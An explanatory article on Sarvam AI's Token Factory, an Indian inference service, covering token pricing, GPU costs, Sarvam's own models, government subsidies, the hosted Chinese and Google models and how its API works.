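# Sarvam AI's Token Factory: the models it offers, how it works, its prices and its hosting in India

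## What an inference service is, and who Sarvam AI is

Token Factory is the Indian company Sarvam AI's service for running language models on computers in India. Customers pay by the amount of text the models process. Sarvam unveiled it in the week of 16 November 2026, according to *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle. The service offers Sarvam's own models and models from other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI.

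### Tokens, models and machines

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, small units that are often only part of a word. A tokenizer might keep "the" whole and cut "unaffordable" into "un", "afford" and "able". In ordinary English prose, three words come to about four tokens. Companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token, counting both what the model reads and what it writes.

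Inference means running a finished model to get an answer. Training comes earlier and sets the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine what it will write. When a bank's customer asks a chatbot about opening hours, producing the reply is inference, and the training may have ended months before. The developer pays for training once per model, but the cost of inference grows with every question.

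Some developers publish their models' weights instead of keeping them private, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, is one of these open-weight models.

Suitable computers are mostly those with GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first built for drawing images. Running a language model consists largely of multiplications, and GPUs can do many of them at once. Memory is often a tighter limit than computing speed. Nvidia's H100, a common GPU for this work, has 80 gigabytes. A model with 105 billion parameters, the size of Sarvam's largest, needs 210 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it takes at least three H100s just to store its parameters.

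Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation but not memory. The model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small component selects a few of them for each token. A model with 128 experts might use eight for one token and a different eight for the next. Sarvam says it uses this design in its own large models because it can increase the number of parameters without more computation per token. All the experts still have to sit in GPU memory, because the next token may need any of them. Such a model therefore costs much less per token on a busy machine than on a quiet one.

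Programs use a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. A request to Token Factory contains the model's name, the text of the question and, usually, a limit on the answer's length. An accounting program can use the API to send a thousand invoices to a model for sorting, without anyone opening a chat window.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request, prompt and answer together. Sarvam's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, the documentation for one of the Chinese models, lists a window of 1,048,576 tokens. A prompt of one million tokens leaves 48,576 for the model's reasoning and answer.

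### Why a company rents a model it could download

The weights of these models are free to download, so customers of an inference service pay to have the models run. Token Factory's appeal, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), is that businesses can use several models without setting up or managing their own computing infrastructure.

The machines are the obvious expense. Public figures for India come from bids the government collected from cloud companies for a subsidised computing scheme. In MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a release from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, the lowest bid for eight H100s was ₹1,224 an hour on demand, or ₹1,072.80 an hour for a customer who took them for a month. Thirty days at the monthly rate come to about ₹772,000. A buyer outside the scheme could expect to pay much more. The ministry's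 first round of bids, reported in MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), brought the on-demand price of a single H100 down to ₹170 an hour, against a market price of ₹480.

That rent is due even when no one is using the model. If a company uses its eight GPUs only during office hours, 40 of the 168 hours in a week, each hour of use costs about ₹4,500 instead of ₹1,073. Even during those hours, one company may not use the machine's full capacity. The cloud company Vultr, in *How to Deploy Sarvam 105b on NVIDIA GPUs*, splits that model across eight GPUs and allows up to 1,024 requests to run at once. Few companies have a thousand requests arriving together, but a service with hundreds of customers may, and it can spread the rent over all of them.

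Running a model also takes skilled engineers. Vultr's instructions fit in one command, but that command sets how to divide the model, how much GPU memory to fill and how many tokens to process in a batch, and the right values depend on the traffic. For its own service, Sarvam wants engineers who can do much more than choose these values. Its job advertisement *Performance Engineer, Inference* is for someone who can read and modify the source code of the serving software, and run a system that spreads the handling of each request over several machines. A company that wants a model to summarise its contracts is unlikely to hire such an engineer.

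Renting doesn't suit every firm. A firm with heavy, steady traffic can keep its own GPUs busy, and some firms cannot send their data outside the company. Sarvam sells to these firms too, offering installations in their private clouds or on their premises.

### Developers, hosts and routers

Companies that sell model access by the token differ in what they control. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own closed models. Nobody else can run these models without the developer's permission, so customers must accept the terms of the developer or of a cloud company it has licensed.

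A host, such as Together AI or Fireworks AI, runs open-weight models on GPUs that it owns or rents. Any host can offer the same models, so hosts compete on price, speed, reliability and location.

A router, such as OpenRouter, sits between customers and hosts. It gives the customer one account and one API, and passes each request to a host that serves the chosen model. The customer has a wide choice and can switch when one host is down, but their data passes through an additional company.

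Token Factory hosts models developed by DeepSeek and others, as well as Sarvam's own. Sarvam publishes guides for customers who want to move from OpenRouter, Fireworks AI or Together AI, which suggests it sees them as competitors. Yotta Data Services, a cloud company that has supplied GPUs to Sarvam, also offers an inference service in India, Shakti Studio. Yotta calls it "an AI Token Factory" and bills for tokens or for minutes of GPU use, according to Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

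### Sarvam and the price of writing in Hindi

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in Bengaluru in 2023. Both came from AI4Bharat, a research effort on Indian-language AI at IIT Madras, according to The Next Web's *Sarvam becomes India's newest AI unicorn with a $234m round*. They wanted to build models for languages that the large American developers had neglected, and because of that neglect, those developers' models use more tokens for text in these languages.

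A tokenizer gets its vocabulary from a sample of text. In the most common method, software starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If most of the sample is English, most of the joined pieces will be English. The tokenizer then splits text in other scripts into fragments, sometimes into single bytes. The problem is especially bad for Indian scripts, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for each of their characters. The greeting *namaste* has six characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and so takes eighteen bytes, while "Hello" takes five and is normally a single token.

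By Sarvam's count, other multilingual models needed four to eight tokens per word in Indian languages. English takes about 1.3 tokens per word, so at the same price per token, a customer pays three to six times as much for an Indian-language text with the same number of words. Answers also take longer, since the model writes one token at a time. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 96,000 words of English but only 16,000 to 32,000 in an Indian language.

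Sarvam built its early tokenizer to close this gap, and reported that it used 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word. These counts date from 2024, and newer models from other developers may well do better. Even so, per-token prices can mislead anyone comparing models for Hindi or Tamil text, because a model that splits the text into three times as many tokens must cost a third as much per token to match the total price.

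In 2024 Sarvam released Sarvam 2B, a small open model for tasks such as translation and summarising, along with a set of business products. Inc42 reported that Raghavan said most companies in the field either build base models, adapt existing ones or work with prompts, and that Sarvam wanted to do all three. Sarvam-1 followed, with two billion parameters. The company said the model beat Google's and Meta's models of similar size and came close to an eight-billion-parameter Meta model while running four to six times faster, as TelecomTalk reported in *Sarvam AI Launches Sarvam-1, New Language Model Optimised for Indian Languages*. Sarvam-M, with 24 billion parameters, came out in May 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially.

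Investors had put $41 million into Sarvam by December 2023, and much larger sums followed in 2026. Bloomberg dates the company's $1.5 billion valuation to April of that year, and Outlook Business reported the same figure while the funding round was still open, before Sarvam announced it. Sarvam gave the figure on 15 June in *Announcing Series B* (2026), when it had raised $234 million of a planned $300 million. The IT services company HCLTech led the round with $150 million for 10.5% of the shares, and Nvidia joined in August. By late October Sarvam had raised $345 million in the year, or 87% of all funding for Indian start-ups building AI for Indian languages, as Das reported in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (2026).

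### What the IndiaAI Mission gives, and what it asks

Sarvam also has government backing. The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion). In January 2025 IndiaAI, the agency that runs the programme, invited proposals for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt to particular tasks) and received 506. On 26 April 2025 the government selected Sarvam to build an open-source model of 120 billion parameters for use in administration and public services. In May it also selected three other start-ups, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI.

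The support consists mainly of GPU time. Sarvam received the use of 4,096 H100s at Yotta for six months, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore against a project cost of ₹246.71 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. That cost works out at just under ₹140 per GPU per hour, almost exactly the lowest six-month bid the ministry had received, so it seems to be almost entirely GPU rent. After public criticism of Token Factory, Kumar said that the subsidy went to the cloud providers and paid for training, and that the new service runs on GPUs Sarvam procured privately, as reported in Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026).

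The government's share of the bill is less clear. In January 2025 the ministry promised eligible users up to 40% of their GPU costs, and ₹98.68 crore is 40% of ₹246.71 crore. A later government paper, PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), gives a figure of up to 25% of computing costs for start-ups building models, through a mix of grants and equity. Outlook Business quoted an unnamed source who said foundation models would get 100% and other work, including inference, would get 40%.

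In return for its support, the government received debentures from Sarvam that must convert into shares, and officials expected a stake of 1–2%, according to Free Press Journal, which cites The Economic Times. IndiaAI had said in advance that it would provide grants or computing credits first, paid out as a project reached its milestones, and equity-based funding afterwards. At the exchange rate of HCLTech's purchase, a 40% subsidy (₹98.68 crore) is roughly 0.7% of a company worth $1.5 billion, and a full subsidy (₹246.71 crore) is roughly 1.7%. The reported stake therefore fits a full subsidy better, but debentures commonly convert at a discount, so the size of the subsidy remains uncertain.

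The call required applicants to train their models on Indian datasets and comply with India's data protection law. Outlook Business reported in *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* that the government may also use the supported models for public purposes. Sarvam promised to release its models under permissive licences after Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why taxpayer-funded work should stay closed. The criteria in the ministry's announcement cover the proposed model and the company's ability to build it. They do not restrict selling access to other developers' models, though Sarvam's own agreement with the government could contain further conditions.

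## From its own models to a beta of other developers' models, February to October 2026

Sarvam first showed the models it had trained on the government's GPUs at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. Sarvam 30B, the smaller model, is for live conversation. Sarvam 105B is for longer documents and harder reasoning, and is a little smaller than the 120-billion-parameter model the government had selected the company to build. In March Sarvam published the weights of both on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and on AIKosh, the Indian government's equivalent. According to CIOL, the licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, so other hosts could now sell access to them too.

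### How Sarvam built the two models

Both are mixture-of-experts models with 128 experts in each expert layer. For every token, Sarvam 30B uses six of them and Sarvam 105B uses eight, plus one shared expert that handles all tokens, according to Nvidia, whose engineers worked on both models. ETV Bharat's report from the summit, *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models*, lists one billion active parameters, those used for each token, for the 30B model and nine billion for the 105B. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, published when the company released the weights, gives 2.4 billion for the 30B. The two figures for the 30B may differ because some developers leave the tables that convert tokens into numbers out of the count.

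Sarvam trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens of text and the larger one, Sarvam 105B, on 12 trillion. Sarvam 105B still took nearly three times as much computation, because training computation grows roughly with active parameters times tokens. The text included code, web pages, mathematics and a large share in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, and other models generated some of it. Sarvam then fine-tuned the models on example answers and trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the good attempts. The software checked some results directly, for instance by running the code, and graded others against a written marking scheme. Sarvam left out tasks that earlier versions or other open models always or never solved, because a model learns little from either.

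By Sarvam's account, it trained its models from scratch, without starting from another developer's weights, but it did use outside data. It took fine-tuning prompts from open datasets, although it produced the answers itself, and Nvidia's customer story *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists Nvidia's own Nemotron datasets among the things Sarvam used. Pratyush Kumar's claim at the summit that everything Sarvam had built was "from scratch, with no data dependency" (Business Today, 2026) is therefore too strong about the data. The customer story also reports that training scaled almost linearly across the 4,096 H100s at Yotta, so doubling the number of GPUs nearly doubled the speed.

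The two models use different kinds of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. For every token it has read, a model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, in GPU memory. This KV cache can fill that memory when there are long prompts and many users. Sarvam 30B saves space with grouped-query attention, in which several of the model's parallel attention units share one set of keys and values. Sarvam 105B uses multi-head latent attention, which stores the keys and values in compressed form. DeepSeek's V3 model uses a similar method.

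Sarvam compared the 105B model with three open models of similar size. It did well in mathematics and general knowledge, but on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, it scored 45.0 against 57.6 for Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air. In Indian languages it won 90% of comparisons on average. For that test, Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, in both native and Latin script, and used Google's Gemini 3 to judge the answers. Because Sarvam designed the test itself, the result is weak evidence for a margin that large. It still gave customers with Tamil or Hindi text some reason to choose Sarvam 105B, though anyone who wanted a programming assistant had reason to choose another model.

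### Serving Sarvam 30B with Nvidia

A voice agent has to answer quickly or the caller will think the line has gone dead. Sarvam and Nvidia therefore required Sarvam 30B to deliver the first token within one second and later tokens less than 15 milliseconds apart (about 67 tokens a second) for 95% of requests. They aimed to serve as many people at once as possible within those limits.

The engineers modelled the traffic as requests averaging 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens. That suits a phone call, where the model processes long instructions and the conversation so far, then generates a few sentences. They started with SGLang, an open-source serving program, on two H100 GPUs, each holding half the experts.

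The engineers timed every step within a single layer of the model, with 32 requests running at once. The heavy multiplications were already efficient, and much of the waste was in small steps around them. Choosing the experts took 560 microseconds, and normalising the data and marking each token's position took 414. Each of these steps ran as several small programs that repeatedly fetched the same data from memory. The engineers merged them into single programs, which cut the times to 134 and 54 microseconds. The time for the whole layer fell from 3,432 microseconds to 2,575, and these two changes account for 786 of the 857 microseconds saved. The layer now takes a quarter less time (the 34% in Nvidia's heading is the gain in speed).

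They also changed how the GPUs divide the work. Reading a prompt, or prefill, mostly needs computing power, while writing an answer, or decode, is mostly limited by memory access. SGLang normally runs them one at a time, which leaves part of the chip idle. Mixing the two in one batch helped, but running each on its own GPU helped more. This was possible because Sarvam 30B fits on one H100 when each parameter takes one byte.

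| Change | Gain | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Merged steps | 1.3 times | Speed of one layer during prefill, on two H100s |
| Prefill and decode in the same batch | 15% | Total throughput on H100s |
| Prefill and decode on separate GPUs | 1.5 times | Output speed per user, against the original H100 set-up |
| H100 changes together | 2 times | Overall performance, against the original H100 set-up |
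| The same work on a Blackwell GPU, with four-bit weights | 4 times | Throughput at 75 tokens a second per user, against the original H100 set-up |

The fourfold gain on Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, comes from both better software and a better chip. A company already using the improved H100 version would get a twofold gain by moving to Blackwell, or 2.8-fold if its users needed faster output. Part of this gain comes from storing each parameter in four bits, which can make a model less accurate, and Nvidia gives no accuracy scores for Sarvam 30B in that form. Nvidia sells the chips and bought shares in Sarvam a few months later.

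In its own post, Sarvam claims three to six times the throughput per GPU of Qwen3, a Chinese model, on H100s. That figure excludes the gain from separate GPUs. For Indian-language text, Sarvam claims an advantage of up to ten times, which it attributes to its tokenizer.

These figures can't be carried over to the models that Sarvam later hosted for others. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so decode takes up far more of the work than in a phone call. For such traffic, Nvidia suggests mixing in smaller pieces of prefill or not mixing at all. The experience was probably more useful to Sarvam than the figures, since it now had engineers who could find out what was slowing a model down on a GPU.

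### A shrinking list of chat models

In May, Sarvam began serving Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B with their full context windows, 64,000 tokens for the 30B and 128,000 for the 105B, according to Sarvam AI's changelog for May 2026. It withdrew the older Sarvam-M in June, according to Sarvam AI's changelog for June 2026. In July it withdrew Sarvam 30B from its API and told customers to move to Sarvam 105B, by then the only Sarvam chat model it supported, according to Sarvam AI's changelog for July 2026.

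The API had previously accepted the names of some of Google's Gemma models, but Sarvam removed them in March 2026, according to the company's changelog. So by late July it offered no chat model that could take an image or a document of more than 128,000 tokens.

### The Epoch conference

On Thursday 30 July Sarvam opened Epoch, its first developer conference, in Bengaluru. The date comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *印度人工智能企业 Sarvam AI 将开发 T 级模型* (2026). Sarvam announced a service that would let developers run leading models on servers in India. Vivek Raghavan called the aim "token sovereignty", meaning that more of India's demand for AI computing would be met domestically, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The service was then called Sarvam Inference, according to Dhruvaraj's *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it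 survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026), which puts the company's supply of Blackwell chips at about 2,000 and its daily traffic at ten million API calls. The traffic figure comes from Sarvam and probably includes its speech products.

Kumar also announced a model of more than a trillion parameters, nearly ten times the size of Sarvam 105B. Sarvam would train it from scratch in India for coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and Kumar expected it within six months, or by the end of January 2027. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters need at least 25 H100s just to store them, so the model would demand much more of Sarvam's serving system as well as its training. To help with the research, Sarvam brought in Devendra Chaplot, most recently of Elon Musk's xAI, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot*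 (2026). Kanchwala describes him as an adviser.

Sarvam also presented a new price for Sarvam 105B, $0.80 per million "blended" tokens, against $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The $0.80 seems to be the price of output alone, though a blended price should average input and output. Sarvam AI's changelog for August 2026 lists ₹73.2 per million output tokens, which is exactly $0.80 at ₹91.5 to the dollar, and the same rate turns the other new prices for chat models into round dollar amounts. Input cost ₹29.28, or $0.32. The comparison is fair if the two rival prices are also for output. Existing customers still faced a steep rise, as they had paid ₹16 for output until 5 August.

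### Two models for approved customers

Sarvam at first offered only two models from other developers, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Google's Gemma 4 31B, according to its *Open-Source Models* documentation as it stood on 7 August. Both were in beta. Customers had to ask Sarvam to approve their API key, and the service rejected requests from unapproved keys before they reached a model. A sample error message in the documentation has an identifier beginning with 20260729, so the system was probably running by 29 July, the day before Epoch.

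Each model added a capability that Sarvam's own models lacked. GLM-5.2 could handle 524,288 tokens per request, four times as many as Sarvam 105B, and returned its reasoning separately from its answer. Gemma accepted images.

Like Sarvam, the French model developer Mistral started hosting a competitor's model that summer. It added GLM-5.2 on 6 August, without modifying it, according to Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026). Mistral offered a context window of a million tokens, about twice Sarvam's. A host can set a shorter limit than the model allows, often to save GPU memory, so customers choosing between hosts need to compare context limits as well as models and prices.

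Sarvam put the new models at a separate web address ending in /v2/chat/completions, and the older /v1 address did not accept requests for them. Sarvam 105B worked at both addresses, but its version for voice conversations worked only at /v1. Customers could use their existing keys and credits. Sarvam told them they only had to change the model's name in a request, which was true for programs that already used /v2, but programs written for /v1 also needed the new address.

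### Sarvam's advice to use Sarvam

Sarvam warned prominently in its documentation that these models were "not tuned for Indian languages". It recommended its own models for Indian languages, Indian scripts or text that mixed languages, and wrote in its guide to choosing a model that "in most cases the answer is a Sarvam model". It suggested GLM-5.2 for very long prompts or visible reasoning, and Gemma for conversations about images. For forms and invoices, it recommended its own document model over Gemma.

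On Indian languages the advice was reasonable. Sarvam had trained its model for them and had at least tested it.

But Sarvam also recommended the 105B model for the "highest quality reasoning or agentic work" (tasks in which a model plans and uses other software over many steps), and it had much less evidence for this recommendation. Its published tests compared Sarvam 105B with GLM-4.5-Air, an older and smaller model in the same family as GLM-5.2. Sarvam stated in the same documentation that it did not evaluate the models it hosted, so it had no results of its own to compare with GLM-5.2's.

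Outside assessments disagreed. Two of the 257 models on sale in August came from India, according to Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026), whose headline also called the Indian AI "the weakest". In *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of useful work. This was close to the scores of some proprietary models. By 21 November Sarvam had changed its advice. Sarvam AI's *Open-Weight Models*, the later version of the same documentation, recommended GLM-5.3 for coding and agents and described its reasoning as the strongest. The new title is also more accurate, because "open-source" suggests that a developer has published more than the weights.

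Sarvam took responsibility for access, billing and availability, but not for how accurate these models were, how well they handled a language or which questions they refused. It also warned that it might update or withdraw the models at any time, and that each came with its own licence terms.

Some of the faults listed in the documentation could make customers pay for empty output. GLM-5.2 reasoned before every answer, and this reasoning counted towards the limit on output. If the limit was too low, the reasoning used it all up and the customer paid for an empty answer. The model also returned nothing when a customer asked for output in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, without first turning the reasoning off. If a customer using Gemma chose JSON in the settings and also asked for it in the prompt, the model produced blank space until it reached the limit, and the customer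 paid for that too.

### DeepSeek, Kimi and MiMo

Sarvam next added DeepSeek V4 Flash. The documentation of 7 August did not list it, but by 2 September Sarvam had it in beta, with its own page, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. Its context window was 1,048,576 tokens, twice that of GLM-5.2, and its input and output prices were each less than a sixth of GLM-5.2's.

V4 Flash and GLM-5.2 scored almost the same on quality if Sarvam was running the latest version of V4 Flash, but Sarvam's page does not show which version it served. DeepSeek had updated the model over the summer, and the new version, labelled 0731, scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2. The April preview had scored 40. Sarvam recommended GLM-5.2 over V4 Flash only to customers who had already chosen GLM for their long documents.

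DeepSeek V4 Flash was also cheaper per token than Sarvam 105B, at ₹19.8 per million input tokens and ₹59.4 per million output tokens. For English text, users got a context window eight times as large at a lower price. Per-token prices alone were not enough to choose a model for Hindi, for which Sarvam still recommended its own model.

Sarvam's records are less precise about when it added the next models. At some point after 7 August it began to offer Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which in August had the highest score of any open-weight model on the same index, at 57. It also added MiMo V2.6 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Sarvam had withdrawn all three models by 20 November. In its changelog entry about the withdrawal on that date, it directs customers who want the lowest price to another model, GLM-5.3 Flash, so one of the MiMo models had probably been the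 cheapest until then.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 replaced V4 Flash, and Sarvam reused the old model's documentation page for it. Unlike V4 Flash, it accepts images. It also began in beta, and Sarvam later made it generally available, so any API key could call it without approval. The changelog entry for general availability has no date. If 1017 stands for 17 October, as 0731 seems to stand for 31 July, the release came between that day and 20 November. The changelog runs from newest to oldest, and this entry is below the first ones to use the name Token Factory, so general access came before them.

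## The November 2026 launch: the models and the single API

Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Sarvam opened Token Factory to developers and companies on Tuesday 17 November 2026 and announced it in a blog post the same day. The company presented the service as a single API for its own models and foreign ones. Most of the models come from abroad, but the computing takes place in India. The article also quotes Vivek Raghavan, who complained at the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", much as it had once exported cotton and imported cloth.

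Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, and Rafay, which makes software for GPU clouds, each have their own product called Token Factory.

Much of what Sarvam launched was already running. The main change was that customers no longer needed approval for most models. GLM-5.3, Z.AI's successor to GLM-5.2, still required approval during the beta, according to Sarvam's *GLM-5.3*, but by late November it was open to everyone.

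### The catalogue

By late November the catalogue had twelve models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 also comes in a faster "interactive" version, which has its own name in the API. The recommended uses in the table come from Sarvam. K means about a thousand tokens and M about a million.

| Model | Developer | Context window | Input | Recommended use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | 128K | Text | Reasoning, coding and agents in Indian languages | Serverless |
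| Sarvam 105B Conversations | Sarvam, India | 32K | Text | Live dialogue and voice agents | Serverless |
| Sarvam Prism | Sarvam, India | 32K | Text | Choosing between given options | Serverless |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI, China | 1M | Text | Software engineering and long agent tasks | Serverless |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.AI, China | 1M | Text, images | Faster reasoning, including about images | Serverless |
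| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 256K | Text, images | Quick answers and image understanding | Serverless |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek, China | 1M | Text, images | Long documents and agents at low cost | Serverless |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Interactive | DeepSeek, China | 1M | Text, images | Long answers that users watch as they appear | Serverless |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1M | Text | Harder reasoning about text | Provisioned Throughput |
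| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 1M | Text, images, video | Reasoning about images and video | Provisioned Throughput |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 256K | Text, images | Mid-size reasoning and use of tools | Provisioned Throughput |
| Clef | Not named by Sarvam | 64K | Text, images | Choosing between given options, including about images | Provisioned Throughput |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Google, US | 8K | Text | Search and grouping of texts | Provisioned Throughput |

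Six of the twelve models are Chinese, three are Sarvam's and two are Google's. The twelfth, Clef, is probably another company's, since Sarvam's price list separates it from Sarvam's own models. Among the seven chat models from other developers, only Google's Gemma isn't Chinese. A customer who wants to avoid Chinese models can therefore chat with Gemma or Sarvam's own models, but has to use Gemma to discuss images. None of these has a context window close to a million tokens.

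Despite its name, GLM-5.3 Flash is a large model. It has 320 billion parameters, about three times as many as Sarvam 105B, and uses 18 billion of them for each token, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash*, documentation from Doubleword, another inference service. Qwen 3.8 27B is much smaller, with 27 billion parameters. Doubleword's *Qwen3.8 27B* describes it as a compact model for reasoning, coding and images.

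Sarvam changed the list within days of the launch. It replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and withdrew the two MiMo models, leaving no Xiaomi models in the catalogue. Business Standard already included Kimi K3.1 Pro in its description of the service on 20 November. Sarvam gave no reason for the withdrawals in its changelog. A program that still requests one of the old models should get an unknown-model error, so its owner has to choose another model and test it. Sarvam added Qwen 3.8 27B, Clef and EmbeddingGemma 2 at about the same time.

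Sarvam 105B also changed, but kept its name. Sarvam moved both chat versions to new weights called Sarvam-105B-1711, where 1711 presumably stands for the launch date, 17 November. According to Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, the upgrade improved reasoning, tool use and ability in Indian languages. Sarvam correctly told customers that they didn't need to change their code, but the same prompt may now produce a different answer, so a company that had tested its prompts on the old weights should test them again. The name that a customer's program sends for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, by contrast, includes the version.

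### Serverless and Provisioned Throughput

Any API key can call a serverless model, and the customer doesn't have to set up or reserve servers. For a model on Provisioned Throughput, the customer first tells Sarvam which model it wants and how much traffic it expects. Sarvam then sets up capacity and enables the model for every API key in the customer's organisation. Customers pay by the token in both cases.

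Provisioned Throughput is partly a new name for the beta. When Sarvam introduced the label, it applied it to all the models then in beta and wrote that "access works as before". The label is therefore weak evidence that these models have become more dependable.

Idle GPUs are expensive, so a host may want to gauge demand for a large model before loading it, and may therefore offer it only on request. But size cannot be the only reason, because Qwen 3.8 27B is available only on request and is smaller than Gemma 4 31B, which is serverless. Sarvam may expect less demand for Qwen or may have had less time to test it.

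Sarvam's documentation is inconsistent about whether Qwen needs Provisioned Throughput. *Welcome to Model APIs Documentation* includes Qwen in the main table of models but omits it from the list of those that need Provisioned Throughput. The catalogue, price list and changelog all put it on Provisioned Throughput, so the welcome page is probably wrong. Developers can check by requesting the list of models from the API, which includes an "access" field for each model.

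DeepSeek V4 Pro appears in the model list for every customer, including those without access, who get a message explaining the problem if they try to use it. The other four models on Provisioned Throughput appear only after Sarvam enables them, and calling one before then produces the same error as a misspelled name. A developer who tries Kimi K3.1 Pro without access could easily spend time looking for a typo.

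Serverless models have traffic limits because customers share the capacity. On the plan without a monthly fee, a customer can send 50 requests a minute to GLM-5.3, Gemma or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, and 60 to Sarvam 105B. On the Growth plan, these limits rise to 1,000 and 300 respectively. According to Sarvam's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*, the limits apply to the account as a whole, but according to its catalogue, they apply to each API key. If they cover the account, a company with several programs can't increase its total by giving each program its own key, and one busy program can use up the others' allowance.

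### Models that choose instead of writing

The customer sends Prism or Clef some material, a question and a set of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text.

Suppose a shop receives the message "You charged my card twice for the same order" and wants to send it to the right department. The shop gives Prism the message and three options: billing, delivery and technical support. Prism might return 0.94 for billing, 0.04 for delivery and 0.02 for technical support. The shop's software can then forward the message to billing automatically, and send any message whose highest score is below 0.90 to an employee.

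A chat model could also answer "billing", but it might add an explanation, choose a department that doesn't exist or sound just as certain when it is guessing. For automatic decisions, the probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right.

Sarvam tested this before it released Prism in early November. When Prism was at least 90% confident, it was wrong in 2.2% of English answers and 4.4% of answers in Indian languages, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. If the shop's messages resembled the test questions, about 22 of every 1,000 English messages forwarded automatically would go to the wrong department, as would about 44 of every 1,000 in Indian languages. Sarvam also found that Prism made fewer errors than its probabilities predicted at every threshold from 50%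 to 95%. Prism is therefore somewhat too cautious, and the shop's employees would read some messages that the software could have handled.

Of the 25 decision models Sarvam tested that respond in under 100 milliseconds, Prism had the highest average score on three benchmarks, at 71.8. The time limit suits live phone calls, but it excludes slower models that may be more accurate, and tasks such as sorting documents overnight don't need that speed. On Sarvam's own test in Indian languages, Prism scored 82.5, compared with 75 for Perplexity's Decider v1.2.

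Language models sometimes favour an option because of its place in the list. Sarvam reported that changing the order of the options did not change Prism's answer to any of 2,000 questions, but it had put the options in a fixed order before scoring them, so the model received the same input each time. Fixing the order is a sensible precaution for customers, but the result doesn't show that the model itself ignores the order.

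Prism is built on Sarvam 105B and accepts only text. Clef has 27 billion parameters and can also answer questions about images, such as whether a parcel in a photograph is damaged. With Prism, a customer can ask several questions about the same material in one request, and Sarvam counts the material only once. For example, a shop could ask which department should handle a message, whether the customer is angry and whether the matter is urgent. Companies can download Prism's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, train the model further on their own data and run it themselves.

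EmbeddingGemma 2, which also doesn't write text, turns a passage into 768 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A company can convert all its documents in advance, then convert each search query and find the documents with the closest numbers. This way, a search for "money back" can find a page about "refunds".

### One request from start to finish

Sarvam's instructions for new customers show how to have GLM-5.3 summarise the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. The developer first creates an API key in Sarvam's dashboard. The key is a secret string that identifies the account, so anyone who has it can spend the account's credits.

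The developer's program then sends a request to Sarvam's address ending in /v2/chat/completions. The key goes in a header, a line of information that accompanies the request. The request contains three fields. "model" holds the name glm5.3, "messages" holds the question, labelled as coming from the user, and "max_tokens" limits the output to 4,000 tokens. The messages can also include standing instructions, such as to answer in Tamil or avoid financial jargon.

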